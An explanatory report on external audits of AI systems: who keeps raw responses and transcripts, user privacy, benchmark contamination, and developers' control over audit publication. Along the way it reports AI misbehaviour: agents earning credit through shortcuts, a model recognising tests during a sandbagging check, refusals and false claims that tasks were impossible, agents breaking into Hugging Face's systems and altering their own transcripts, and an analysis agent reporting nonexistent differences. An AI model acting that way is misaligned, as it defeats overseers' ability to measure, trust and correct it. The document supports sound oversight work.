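# Outside audits of AI systems: who holds the raw responses and what may be disclosed about users

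## What does an outside auditor of an AI system collect, and who may see it?

In an outside audit of an AI system, a person or organisation independent of the company that built it examines the system or records of its use. Auditors put questions to the system and grade its answers, read conversations that people have had with it, or inspect the company's internal documents, and then report their findings. Government institutes, non-profit groups, commercial testing firms and academics do this work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, an outsider can confirm a company's safety claims, test them with an independent method, and bring expertise that the company lacks.

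An audit also produces a large amount of text. The company may want to read it because it shows where the product fails. Users may want nobody to read it because some of it comes from their private conversations. The public cannot inspect the text directly but needs enough information to judge whether the product is safe. Someone therefore has to decide where to store the text, who may read it, and how much of it to share with each reader of the final report.

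*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "audit" for a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It calls any looser effort to determine a system's or company's properties an "assessment", and notes that most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products. Here, "auditor" means someone who does either kind of work, since an informal tester who holds private conversations faces the same questions as an accredited firm.

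### The parties and the terms

The developer is the company that builds the AI model and usually runs it. A business customer pays for access to the model and uses it to build its own product, such as a tutoring app or a bank's help desk. The user is the person who types messages into the product. A regulator is a public authority with legal power over the developer or the business customer. The public is everyone else with an interest in the audit's results, such as journalists and parents. One company can both build the model and offer the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, in which case there is no separate business customer.

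A raw response is the exact text or action that the system produced, before anyone summarises or scores it. A transcript is the full record of an exchange, including the prompts, the responses, and any logged reasoning or tool use. The difference between them has grown as AI systems have moved from answering single questions to working through long tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes two cases in which the transcript changed how a score was interpreted. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from shortcuts that earned credit without doing the intended work, and excluding those runs lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, checked whether GPT-5.5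 would deliberately underperform when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, which suggested that it would not, but in 52% of those samples the reasoning records held moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised a test.

A finding is a statement by the auditor about how the system behaves, together with the evidence for it. An aggregate result is a count, rate or summary over many users or conversations. A finding may consist only of an aggregate result, or it may rest on a single transcript.

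Custody means control over where records are stored, who may open them and when they are deleted. In the contract excerpts that accompany OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company's confidential information includes the outputs of its unreleased models and any work the tester produced with them. The tester may use that work for research, but needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. A tester under such terms can therefore store every response on its own disk without having the right to show any of them to others.

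### Three kinds of record

What an auditor can protect depends on where a record came from, and above all on who had a copy before the audit began.

An auditor can generate new responses by sending the system its own test prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, describes how a typical test runs. The evaluator states what the test should measure, chooses a set of tasks, and fixes a protocol for selecting items, formatting prompts, querying the model and scoring its responses. Software then sends the prompts, and a second language model often grades the responses. According to the guide, evaluators should check the automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample, so people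 read at least part of the raw material even in an automated test.

These test records usually contain nothing about a real user. The sensitive parts are the auditor's questions, which lose their value once a developer can train on them, and the developer's unreleased technology. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need protection. When the model runs on the developer's computers, as most commercial systems do, the developer can store every prompt and response. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to commit not to view, retain or train on test inputs and outputs without the auditor's explicit consent. OpenAI reports that it has offered outside testers zero data retention "where needed", meaning that it does not store their prompts and responses. If a developer honors such a promise, the auditor can have the only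 copy of the records.

Conversations that users donate to the auditor contain information about real people. A user might export a chat history and send it in, or install a tool that copies conversations as they happen. The user has agreed to this, but a partner, child or colleague they discussed with the chatbot has not. The developer will normally still have its own copy of the conversation. The audit adds a record that the user took part and of how the auditor classified what they wrote, and the auditor can keep both from the developer. People who volunteer their chats may differ from people who do not, so a count among volunteers does not give a rate for all users.

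An auditor's richest source is the logs that the developer or its business customer already holds. Brundage and colleagues list system logs, monitoring tools, and users' reports and complaints among the things a company may open to an auditor. Companies keep conversations for different lengths of time. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and for three years if a human reviewer had looked at them. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise. All six companies appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reports that a US federal court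 order of May 2025 required OpenAI to preserve consumer ChatGPT data even where users had deleted it.

Such logs can be very revealing because, as King and colleagues point out, a conversation carries context that a form does not. It may disclose both that someone has HIV and that the infection came from intravenous drug use. Other outsiders may already have read the logs before an auditor does. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifiable information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material.

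Business customers may also hold users' conversations. King and colleagues found that developers typically leave business customers' data out of model training but train on consumers' chats by default. These practices concern how developers use data, so an auditor can't infer from them who has a copy. If a small company runs a chatbot on a large developer's model, the small company, the developer, or both may have the conversations, and an auditor has to establish which before promising users anything.

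An auditor cannot hide from a developer what the developer already stores, even with encryption or a confidentiality agreement. The auditor can, however, avoid adding to that data and avoid pointing out individual users in it. The second precaution matters because a company with millions of conversations on its servers does not know which are the most painful. If an auditor gave it a list of account numbers, the company could find them.

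### Three recipients

An auditor may give different versions of its report to the developer, a regulator and the public. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes giving the public what it needs to understand the result, without details that would help someone misuse the system. Governments and other trusted bodies may get more sensitive information under controls. Developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to fix the problems. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could see a lightly redacted copy. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

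Both proposals give the developer the most detail, or close to it. This makes sense for a flaw in the model, since the developer can fix it and has little reason to exploit it. It is much less convincing for a finding about users. If a finding reveals that a user wrote a particular sentence on a particular night, the developer can search its logs and find the account, whereas a newspaper reader can probably do nothing with the information. The Canadian AI Safety Institute lists three kinds of material to withhold: datasets with dangerous content, methods of attack, and test questions that could leak into training data. All three concern the design of a test. The list doesn't cover the people whose conversations an auditor has read, so an auditor who works from logs will have to add them.

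Business customers fit badly into any scheme with three recipients. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises an October 2024 workshop at which the security researcher Nicholas Carlini observed that nobody had settled whom to tell about a flaw in a model that other companies have built into their products. The developer can correct the model, but the customer's users face the harm in the meantime.

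### An example: 12 users out of 40,000

A hypothetical case illustrates the conflict. A developer runs a companion chatbot, which people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. An auditor draws a random sample of 40,000 users from the stored logs, with names replaced by codes that the developer can match to accounts. The auditor concludes that the chatbot encouraged 12 of these users to harm themselves. Brundage and colleagues list facilitating self-harm among the risks that auditors should examine.

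The aggregate result is 12 cases among 40,000 sampled users, or 3 in every 10,000. Because the auditor saw only a sample, the true rate may be somewhat higher or lower, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to report that uncertainty as a confidence interval. Here the usual 95% interval is about 1.6 to 5.2 per 10,000. If the chatbot had ten million users, the best estimate would be 3,000 people affected, with a range from roughly 1,600 to 5,200. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in classification. If the auditor's method wrongly flagged one harmless user in every 10,000, about four of the 12 cases would be false. Somebody has to read the conversations closely to rule out such errors.

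The parties want different things from the same 12 records.

| Party | What it wants to know | What would answer the question |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the user wrote before the harmful reply, which model version produced it, whether the fault recurs, and whether the auditor judged the conversation correctly | The transcripts, or enough detail to reproduce the fault |
| The 12 users | Who has read their conversations, whether anyone will contact them, and whether the record could affect their account, work or family | An account of who had access and, for some, an offer of help |
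| The other users | Whether a stranger read their conversations, and whether the chatbot might treat them the same way | A description of the auditor's access, and the rate |
| The public | How often this happens, how serious it is, and whether the developer has fixed it | The rate with its interval, a description of the harm, and a later test |

The auditor can answer the public's questions without names and with almost no quotation. Most of the developer's questions are about the model, but the most direct way to answer them is to share a transcript, which may identify the person who wrote it. The 12 may also disagree about what they want. One might welcome a call from a crisis service, while another might dread a closed account or a police visit, and the auditor cannot ask them without first learning who they are.

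The developer could also find the 12 without any help, because it holds the conversations and can search them once it knows what sort of reply the auditor was looking for. An auditor who withholds the codes avoids pointing out the 12 but cannot prevent this search.

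## Why would an auditor keep raw responses from the developer?

Withholding raw responses can keep information from a developer even when it runs the model itself and has usually produced every response the auditor collects. The developer may not know which responses the auditor counted as failures, or by what rule. If it has kept its promise to store nothing, it no longer has the responses. A response also tends to reveal the prompt, as when an answer to a maths problem restates the problem.

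### Training on the test

If a language model is trained on a test's questions and answers, it can repeat the answers without having the skill the test is meant to measure. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on text from large parts of the internet.

ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI systems on puzzles, publishes some of its puzzles and hides others. Its *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explains that many leading models had trained on data from the code-sharing site GitHub, which contained solutions to the public puzzles. Those models tended to score lower on the hidden puzzles than on the public ones. The Decoder reports a similar drop in an analysis by Poetiq, a company that builds puzzle-solving systems on top of language models.

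Part of the gap may exist because the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, are easier. ARC Prize matched the difficulty of the two sets much more closely in ARC-AGI-2 and expects scores on them to fall within three percentage points of each other, so a difference in difficulty is less likely to explain a large gap there.

### Tuning to the scoring method

A developer that knows how the auditor grades can get a misleading score without training on the test questions. Suppose an auditor tests a filter for harmful messages and measures only the share of harmful messages it catches. The developer can raise that share by making the filter block more messages of every kind, including harmless ones.

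In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne compare this risk with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised the official test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and other signals, and let the emission controls underperform at all other times. An AI developer would not need such a detector, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

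Hiding the questions gives less protection when the format is public. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of ARC Prize's test, consists of small puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and ARC Prize's *Results* gives 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a conventional game before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

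Ning thinks the pattern fits training on that genre of game, though his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results do not rule out a broader gain in reasoning. Neither man can settle the question from scores. Keeping the individual games secret would not have prevented training on the genre.

### Exposing users

The obvious way to check whether the latest version of a chatbot still gives a harmful reply is to send it a real user's messages again. Sending them through the developer's interface gives the developer the user's words, even if the user typed them into another company's product or has since deleted them. A promise not to store prompts may have exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep a chat for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it, even when the customer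 has a zero data retention agreement. Messages about self-harm or abuse seem more likely than most to be flagged, and an auditor would most want to replay those.

Users could also lose their accounts if the developer sees their transcripts. A transcript might show that the user is younger than the service allows, or that they tricked the chatbot into ignoring its rules, and the developer could close the account as a matter of routine enforcement. That could be a serious loss for someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night. People who fear losing their accounts will not volunteer their conversations, so the auditor will see fewer of the cases in which something went wrong.

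### Watching the auditor at work

A developer that reads an auditor's prompts as they arrive can see what the auditor suspects before the auditor has confirmed it. The developer could then prepare a rebuttal, correct only the behaviour being tested before the report appears, or end the auditor's access. An auditor who expects any of this may avoid the questions most likely to annoy the developer.

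Bucknall and colleagues argue that it is hard to trust evaluators' independence or their results unless evaluators have privacy. They also point out that evaluators have little bargaining power, because outside evaluations are voluntary and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part.

ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but promises that no sponsor gets privileged access to its hidden puzzles or can delay or edit a result. Funding rules like these address only part of the problem, because a company can still read prompts that arrive at its own servers.

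### The mutual privacy problem

Developers also have secrets, and auditors need some of them. Bucknall and colleagues call the resulting conflict the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let M be the model's owner, E the evaluator, and Iₘ and Iₑ the information each has.

- Pₘ is the part of Iₘ that the owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and Pₑ is the part of Iₑ that the evaluator wants to keep from the owner.
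- Rₑ is the part of Iₘ that the evaluator requires from the owner, and Rₘ is the part of Iₑ that the owner requires from the evaluator.

"Information" here includes access to a model and assurances about the other side's conduct, as well as facts. A privacy problem exists if one side requires something that the other wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if this happens in both directions:

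Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅

Suppose the auditor of the companion chatbot, after finding the 12 harmful conversations, writes 300 test prompts modelled on them. The auditor wants to run these prompts on the current chatbot with and without its safety filter.

| Set | Contents in this audit |
|---|---|
| Pₘ: what the developer wants to keep private | The model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the version without the filter, and the filter's design |
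| Rₑ: what the auditor requires | Confirmation of which version users get, and access to the version without the filter |
| Pₑ: what the auditor wants to keep private | The 300 prompts, the grading rules, and which 12 conversations it flagged |
| Rₘ: what the developer requires | Assurance that the auditor stayed within agreed limits and stored its data securely, and the prompts and responses behind each reported failure |

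The auditor needs the version without the filter (Rₑ), which the developer wants to keep private (Pₘ), and the auditor wants to withhold the prompts behind the reported failures (Pₑ) even though the developer needs them (Rₘ). Much of the rest of the table involves no conflict. The auditor can run its test without a copy of the weights, and the developer can confirm the version with an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing. If the chatbot fails on nine of the 300 prompts, the developer needs at most those nine for repairs.

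However, the developer's wish for assurance can make this conflict worse. Bucknall and colleagues note that owners may have no explicit need to see the test questions, but may want to observe the evaluator to check that it follows the agreed rules. A developer that observed the whole test would see all 300 prompts.

### Testing through the developer's own interface

Outside evaluators commonly test a commercial model through an API, an interface that passes every prompt and response through the developer's computers. They therefore depend on the developer's promise not to keep them. Bucknall and colleagues doubted whether developers gave outside evaluators zero data retention and whether anyone could verify it. OpenAI says it has offered such terms to testers, which addresses the first doubt for one company but leaves open whether anyone can verify that the data isn't kept.

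ARC Prize divides its hidden puzzles into two sets because of this weakness. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 120 "semi-private" tasks in ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize has sent to commercial APIs at some risk of leakage, and 120 private tasks that are "theoretically free from leakage". Under its current policy, ARC Prize tests leading commercial models on the semi-private tasks, so their scores come from the less protected set. It uses the private tasks for its competition and gives only a few trusted parties access to them.

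ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider it tests, but acknowledges that tasks may still leak over time. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year to replace exposed tasks. It also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores, since a narrowing gap may mean that models have begun to learn the semi-private tasks. This check can reveal a leak only after it has happened, and it becomes less informative as scores approach 100%, because the gap then shrinks whether or not tasks have leaked.

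In June 2026, these rules conflicted with Anthropic's release terms for Claude Fable 5, which required all users to let the company keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests rather than expose its hidden puzzles, and that some other evaluators withheld their prompts.

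In September, Anthropic partly dropped its data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes a planned system that would store monitoring data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic designed the system for business customers, but an auditor could also use it to keep monitoring data in storage the auditor controls.

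Anthropic still requires 30-day retention for its Fable models unless it expressly authorises an exception. ARC Prize now lists scores for Fable 5 on its two older tests and for Fable 5.2, released in November, on all three. Given ARC Prize's rule, Anthropic presumably made an exception. ARC Prize could refuse because developers want its scores, whereas a little-known auditor who refused might not get to test the model.

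A dispute over FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI, shows that a promise may do little to reassure people. OpenAI had access to problems in the set. Epoch AI argued that AI companies benefit from uncontaminated tests, and said it was keeping a separate group of problems that OpenAI could not see. One contributor to the benchmark asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept the agreement, and added that people often fail to notice what they are training on. The separate problems offer a partial check. If a model did much better on problems its developer had seen than on equally difficult unseen ones, outsiders would have reason to suspect training on the test.

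### Why auditors need transcripts as well as scores

An auditor that let the developer run the test and report a score might avoid some of these difficulties, but it would have little chance of noticing if the test had gone wrong.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, went back through 6,390 transcripts from a cybersecurity test. Nine models had each tried 71 tasks ten times. Each task was to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. The newest models solved 55% of the tasks at least once. The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts, then used software to measure how often the problems they found occurred.

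One model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it typically entered into the tool for submitting answers. A pass rate would have counted each refusal as an inability to break into the system. That would be a serious error in a safety test, because someone who found a way around the refusals might get a much more capable attacker than the score suggested. The institute concluded that it could not tell whether the model was capable of tasks it had never tried.

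Other models made a first attempt, then stopped and claimed the task was impossible or asked the user for help. The institute thought different instructions might have kept them working. It calls its results preliminary, and it had not fully checked the labels a language model assigned to some of the messages. But a plain text search also found the refusals, so that finding does not depend on the labels.

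Anthropic's safety filters sometimes passed prompts sent to Claude Fable 5 to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and evaluators could not tell from the answers which model had written them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to separate the two models' work. Scores also depended heavily on how evaluators treated the blocked prompts. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered those prompts and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure.

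### The developer's case for seeing the transcripts

A developer needs to examine the raw responses to repair the faults an audit finds. If an auditor reports only that a chatbot encouraged self-harm in three of every 10,000 users, the company's engineers don't know the cause. The chatbot might be drawing on something it stored from an earlier conversation, imitating a character the user had chosen, or losing track of its instructions after several hours of conversation. Each cause needs a different repair, and the engineers have to reproduce the failure to find out which one is responsible. If they can read the responses, they may also find that the auditor misread a conversation.

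Developers sometimes understand a test result better than the tester. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC Prize's games to two settings that had not been enabled. One lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other turns on compaction, which condenses a long exchange so that the model can continue it. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair if the developer had not made them for the test and every customer could use them. ARC Prize may now report results with and without such features, labelled separately. Because ARC Prize publishes its testing software and some of its games, a developer can investigate low scores in this way without seeing the hidden games.

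Anthropic made a similar point in 2023 about an audit by the group now called METR. Bucknall and colleagues quote the company as saying it could have helped the auditors find concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. They reply that a developer can offer most of that help by giving the auditor more information and access. The auditor may lose some time rediscovering what the company already knew, but they think the auditor's independence may justify the lost time.

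Developers also have a security reason to monitor auditors. An auditor who asks a model to help with a cyberattack may look exactly like a criminal making the same request. Willing reports that Anthropic defended its 30-day rule by citing attempted misuse, including some with stolen or misappropriated business customer logins. The company argued that it could detect sophisticated misuse only by comparing activity across many requests and accounts. If it exempted auditors from monitoring, anyone who stole an auditor's login would also be exempt.

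A wholly secret test would also prevent anyone from checking whether the auditor was competent. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators and that auditors could disclose more about tests in less sensitive areas.

The weight of the developer's argument depends on the purpose of the audit. ARC Prize tells companies that its benchmark is not a development tool and that they should not expect repeated feedback. That seems reasonable for puzzles, where a low score harms nobody. But a chatbot that encourages self-harm needs to be fixed at once, so its developer has a strong claim to see some of the evidence. The auditor could share some of the test prompts the chatbot failed and keep similar ones for a retest, to check whether the developer has corrected the fault or only those examples.

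## What happens when the developer keeps the records and the auditor visits?

An auditor can read a developer's records by visiting its offices. The developer chooses which files to show, which employees may answer questions and, in many cases, what the auditor may publish. In return, the auditor can see material that no public API provides, such as unreleased models and the developer's monitoring records. A visit to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is a useful example because the auditors published many of the terms of the visit.

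### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems, and was on contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the conditions of the visit as well as its results.

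The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. After the first visit, at the end of July, they had questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data. OpenAI invited them back on 5 August to answer them and run more experiments. In their second report to the company, the researchers noted that the data was incomplete, so OpenAI invited them again on 15 August and supplied a fuller set.

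They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent to one another. All of this came from agents working on test tasks and included no conversations with the public, so the visit did not test how an auditor should handle users' private messages.

The investigation covered seven agreed questions:

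- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour
- what the agents did, and in what order
- whether and how they collaborated
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal what they were doing

OpenAI set the range of dates, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation, and its plans for preventing a repeat. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, which might explain some of their behaviour, but the investigators could not pursue this because it was out of scope.

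METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. Free use is a weaker inducement than a fee because METR can't pay salaries with it. But the investigators needed AI models to get through the transcripts in the time they had, so they depended on OpenAI for the tools to analyze the records as well as for the records themselves.

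### A private report and a public one

The investigators gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, the text a model writes while it works out what to do. OpenAI allowed only thirty such excerpts in the public report, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets, adding angle brackets where they were unsure what part of the original meant. Readers can therefore tell the agents' words from the investigators', but cannot check the paraphrases.

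The parties had agreed beforehand that the public report could describe the general scope and terms of the visit. Beyond that, OpenAI could remove any information not already public. It removed some details, including figures and parts of the account of how it had trained and used one internal model. The two sides tried to agree on wording to show readers where something was missing.

The investigators and OpenAI also needed a way to handle removals if they could not agree on how to describe them. The report therefore opens with a "redaction summary statement", in which the investigators declare that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals noted in the text. If OpenAI had removed something important and rejected every description of it, the investigators could have changed this statement to let readers know that the report had a serious gap, without revealing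 what OpenAI had removed.

The statement depends on the investigators' judgement of what is important and covers only their own conclusions. A removed detail might matter a great deal to someone asking a different question, such as whether OpenAI should have trained the model that way.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators made corrections and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They say in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relations with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They write that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it, but they stand by their claims and conclusions.

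The footnote is candid, but readers cannot tell which sentences would have been different. It also suggests that a company can influence a report without asking for any change. As long as visits are voluntary, an auditor has to consider whether the company will refuse future visits after a harsh report.

The August terms were still better for the auditors than those of an ordinary test in June. In that test, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the whole post before METR could publish it. In August, the stated terms let OpenAI remove non-public information.

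Giving the developer the fuller, private report did little harm here, because the excerpts came from OpenAI's own models. If an auditor quoted users' conversations instead, the developer could search its logs for the 100 passages in the private report. Paraphrases marked as such could protect users in both versions of the report, although the investigators at OpenAI used them only to protect the company's secrets.

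### What the visitors could verify

Some agents altered parts of their own transcripts, so a record can be inaccurate even if the developer has kept it from the start.

Visiting auditors also have to find out whether they have received everything relevant. The investigators estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board where most of the communication took place. They also had a copy of the messages to compare with the transcripts, but an auditor who reads a chatbot's logs may have no second record to check them against.

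On other points the investigators relied on OpenAI's word. The company attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. It also attested that they had missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July, a period for which they saw no message board activity.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so their summaries may have made its conduct look better than it was.

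GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for roughly 5% of the agents involved. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They could at least check some of its claims against the original transcripts, which would have been impossible if OpenAI had given them only summaries.

### Access and assurance levels

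*Frontier AI Auditing*, published seven months before the investigators' report, sets out what an auditor should be able to see. Brundage and colleagues would make access proportional to the audit's scope and to the confidence readers want to have in it. An auditor might examine a model's internals and training, review the company's use of computing power and its governance records, and interview staff.

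They suggest two ways to protect secrets during such an audit. The company might show certain information to only part of the audit team, on its premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system might analyse or summarise it for the auditor. The errors at OpenAI are a reason for caution about the second method, because an auditor who never sees the original cannot check the summary against it.

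Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, abbreviated AAL, to tell readers how much an audit can establish.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for all leading developers |
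| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible, technically or organisationally |
| AAL-4 | Whether the company has deceived the auditor in any way that matters to the result | Not yet feasible, technically or organisationally |

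The visit to OpenAI is hard to place on this scale. The investigators saw raw reasoning that most outsiders never see, which suggests a fairly high level. But they studied one incident within dates that OpenAI had chosen and relied on its assurances about missing material, so their access does not support conclusions about the company as a whole.

Brundage and colleagues want the publication process to give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without undue influence on the conclusions. OpenAI's comments in August led to changes in emphasis and tone, which go beyond correcting factual errors. It is impossible to judge whether those changes affected the conclusions without the earlier draft.

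The paper's executive summary gives the need to protect sensitive information as the reason for keeping the full report from the public, and it identifies intellectual property and security-sensitive information as what access arrangements should protect. It mentions user data as something thieves might take from the company. It does not discuss what privacy law would require when an auditor reads users' records, which depends on statutes as much as on contracts.

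### The dispute over who controls publication

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its non-public systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said these evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and leading AI companies. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the accord includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. It did not specify how the reviews should work.

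In October, however, Reuters reported that both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said this was still the case on 5 October. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take what they learned to a competitor. One proposal was for employees to observe the evaluators at work. Another would have barred evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

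One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

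The account of the negotiations comes from unnamed sources, but the companies' replies confirm part of it. Anthropic acknowledged that it would approve some evaluators' reports, and OpenAI that it would redact them. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause may give the company considerable power over a report's conclusions, because confidential details about how it trained a model can also be evidence that the model is dangerous.

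Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they also opposed embedding evaluators who do other significant business with the same developer.

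Anthropic's first choice seems not to meet that last condition. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and will pay for the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. It acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding were not yet settled.

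Visiting auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals may limit what auditors can learn from interviews, whatever their contracts allow.

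### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research and METR had tested OpenAI's models before. Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed claims, models and time periods; approved employees |
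| METR | Misaligned behaviour (conduct its developers did not intend) in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to detect and correct unwanted behaviour | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

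Apollo's terms deal most directly with publication. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. The blogger thezvi quotes the main conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and describes them as essential to the pilot.

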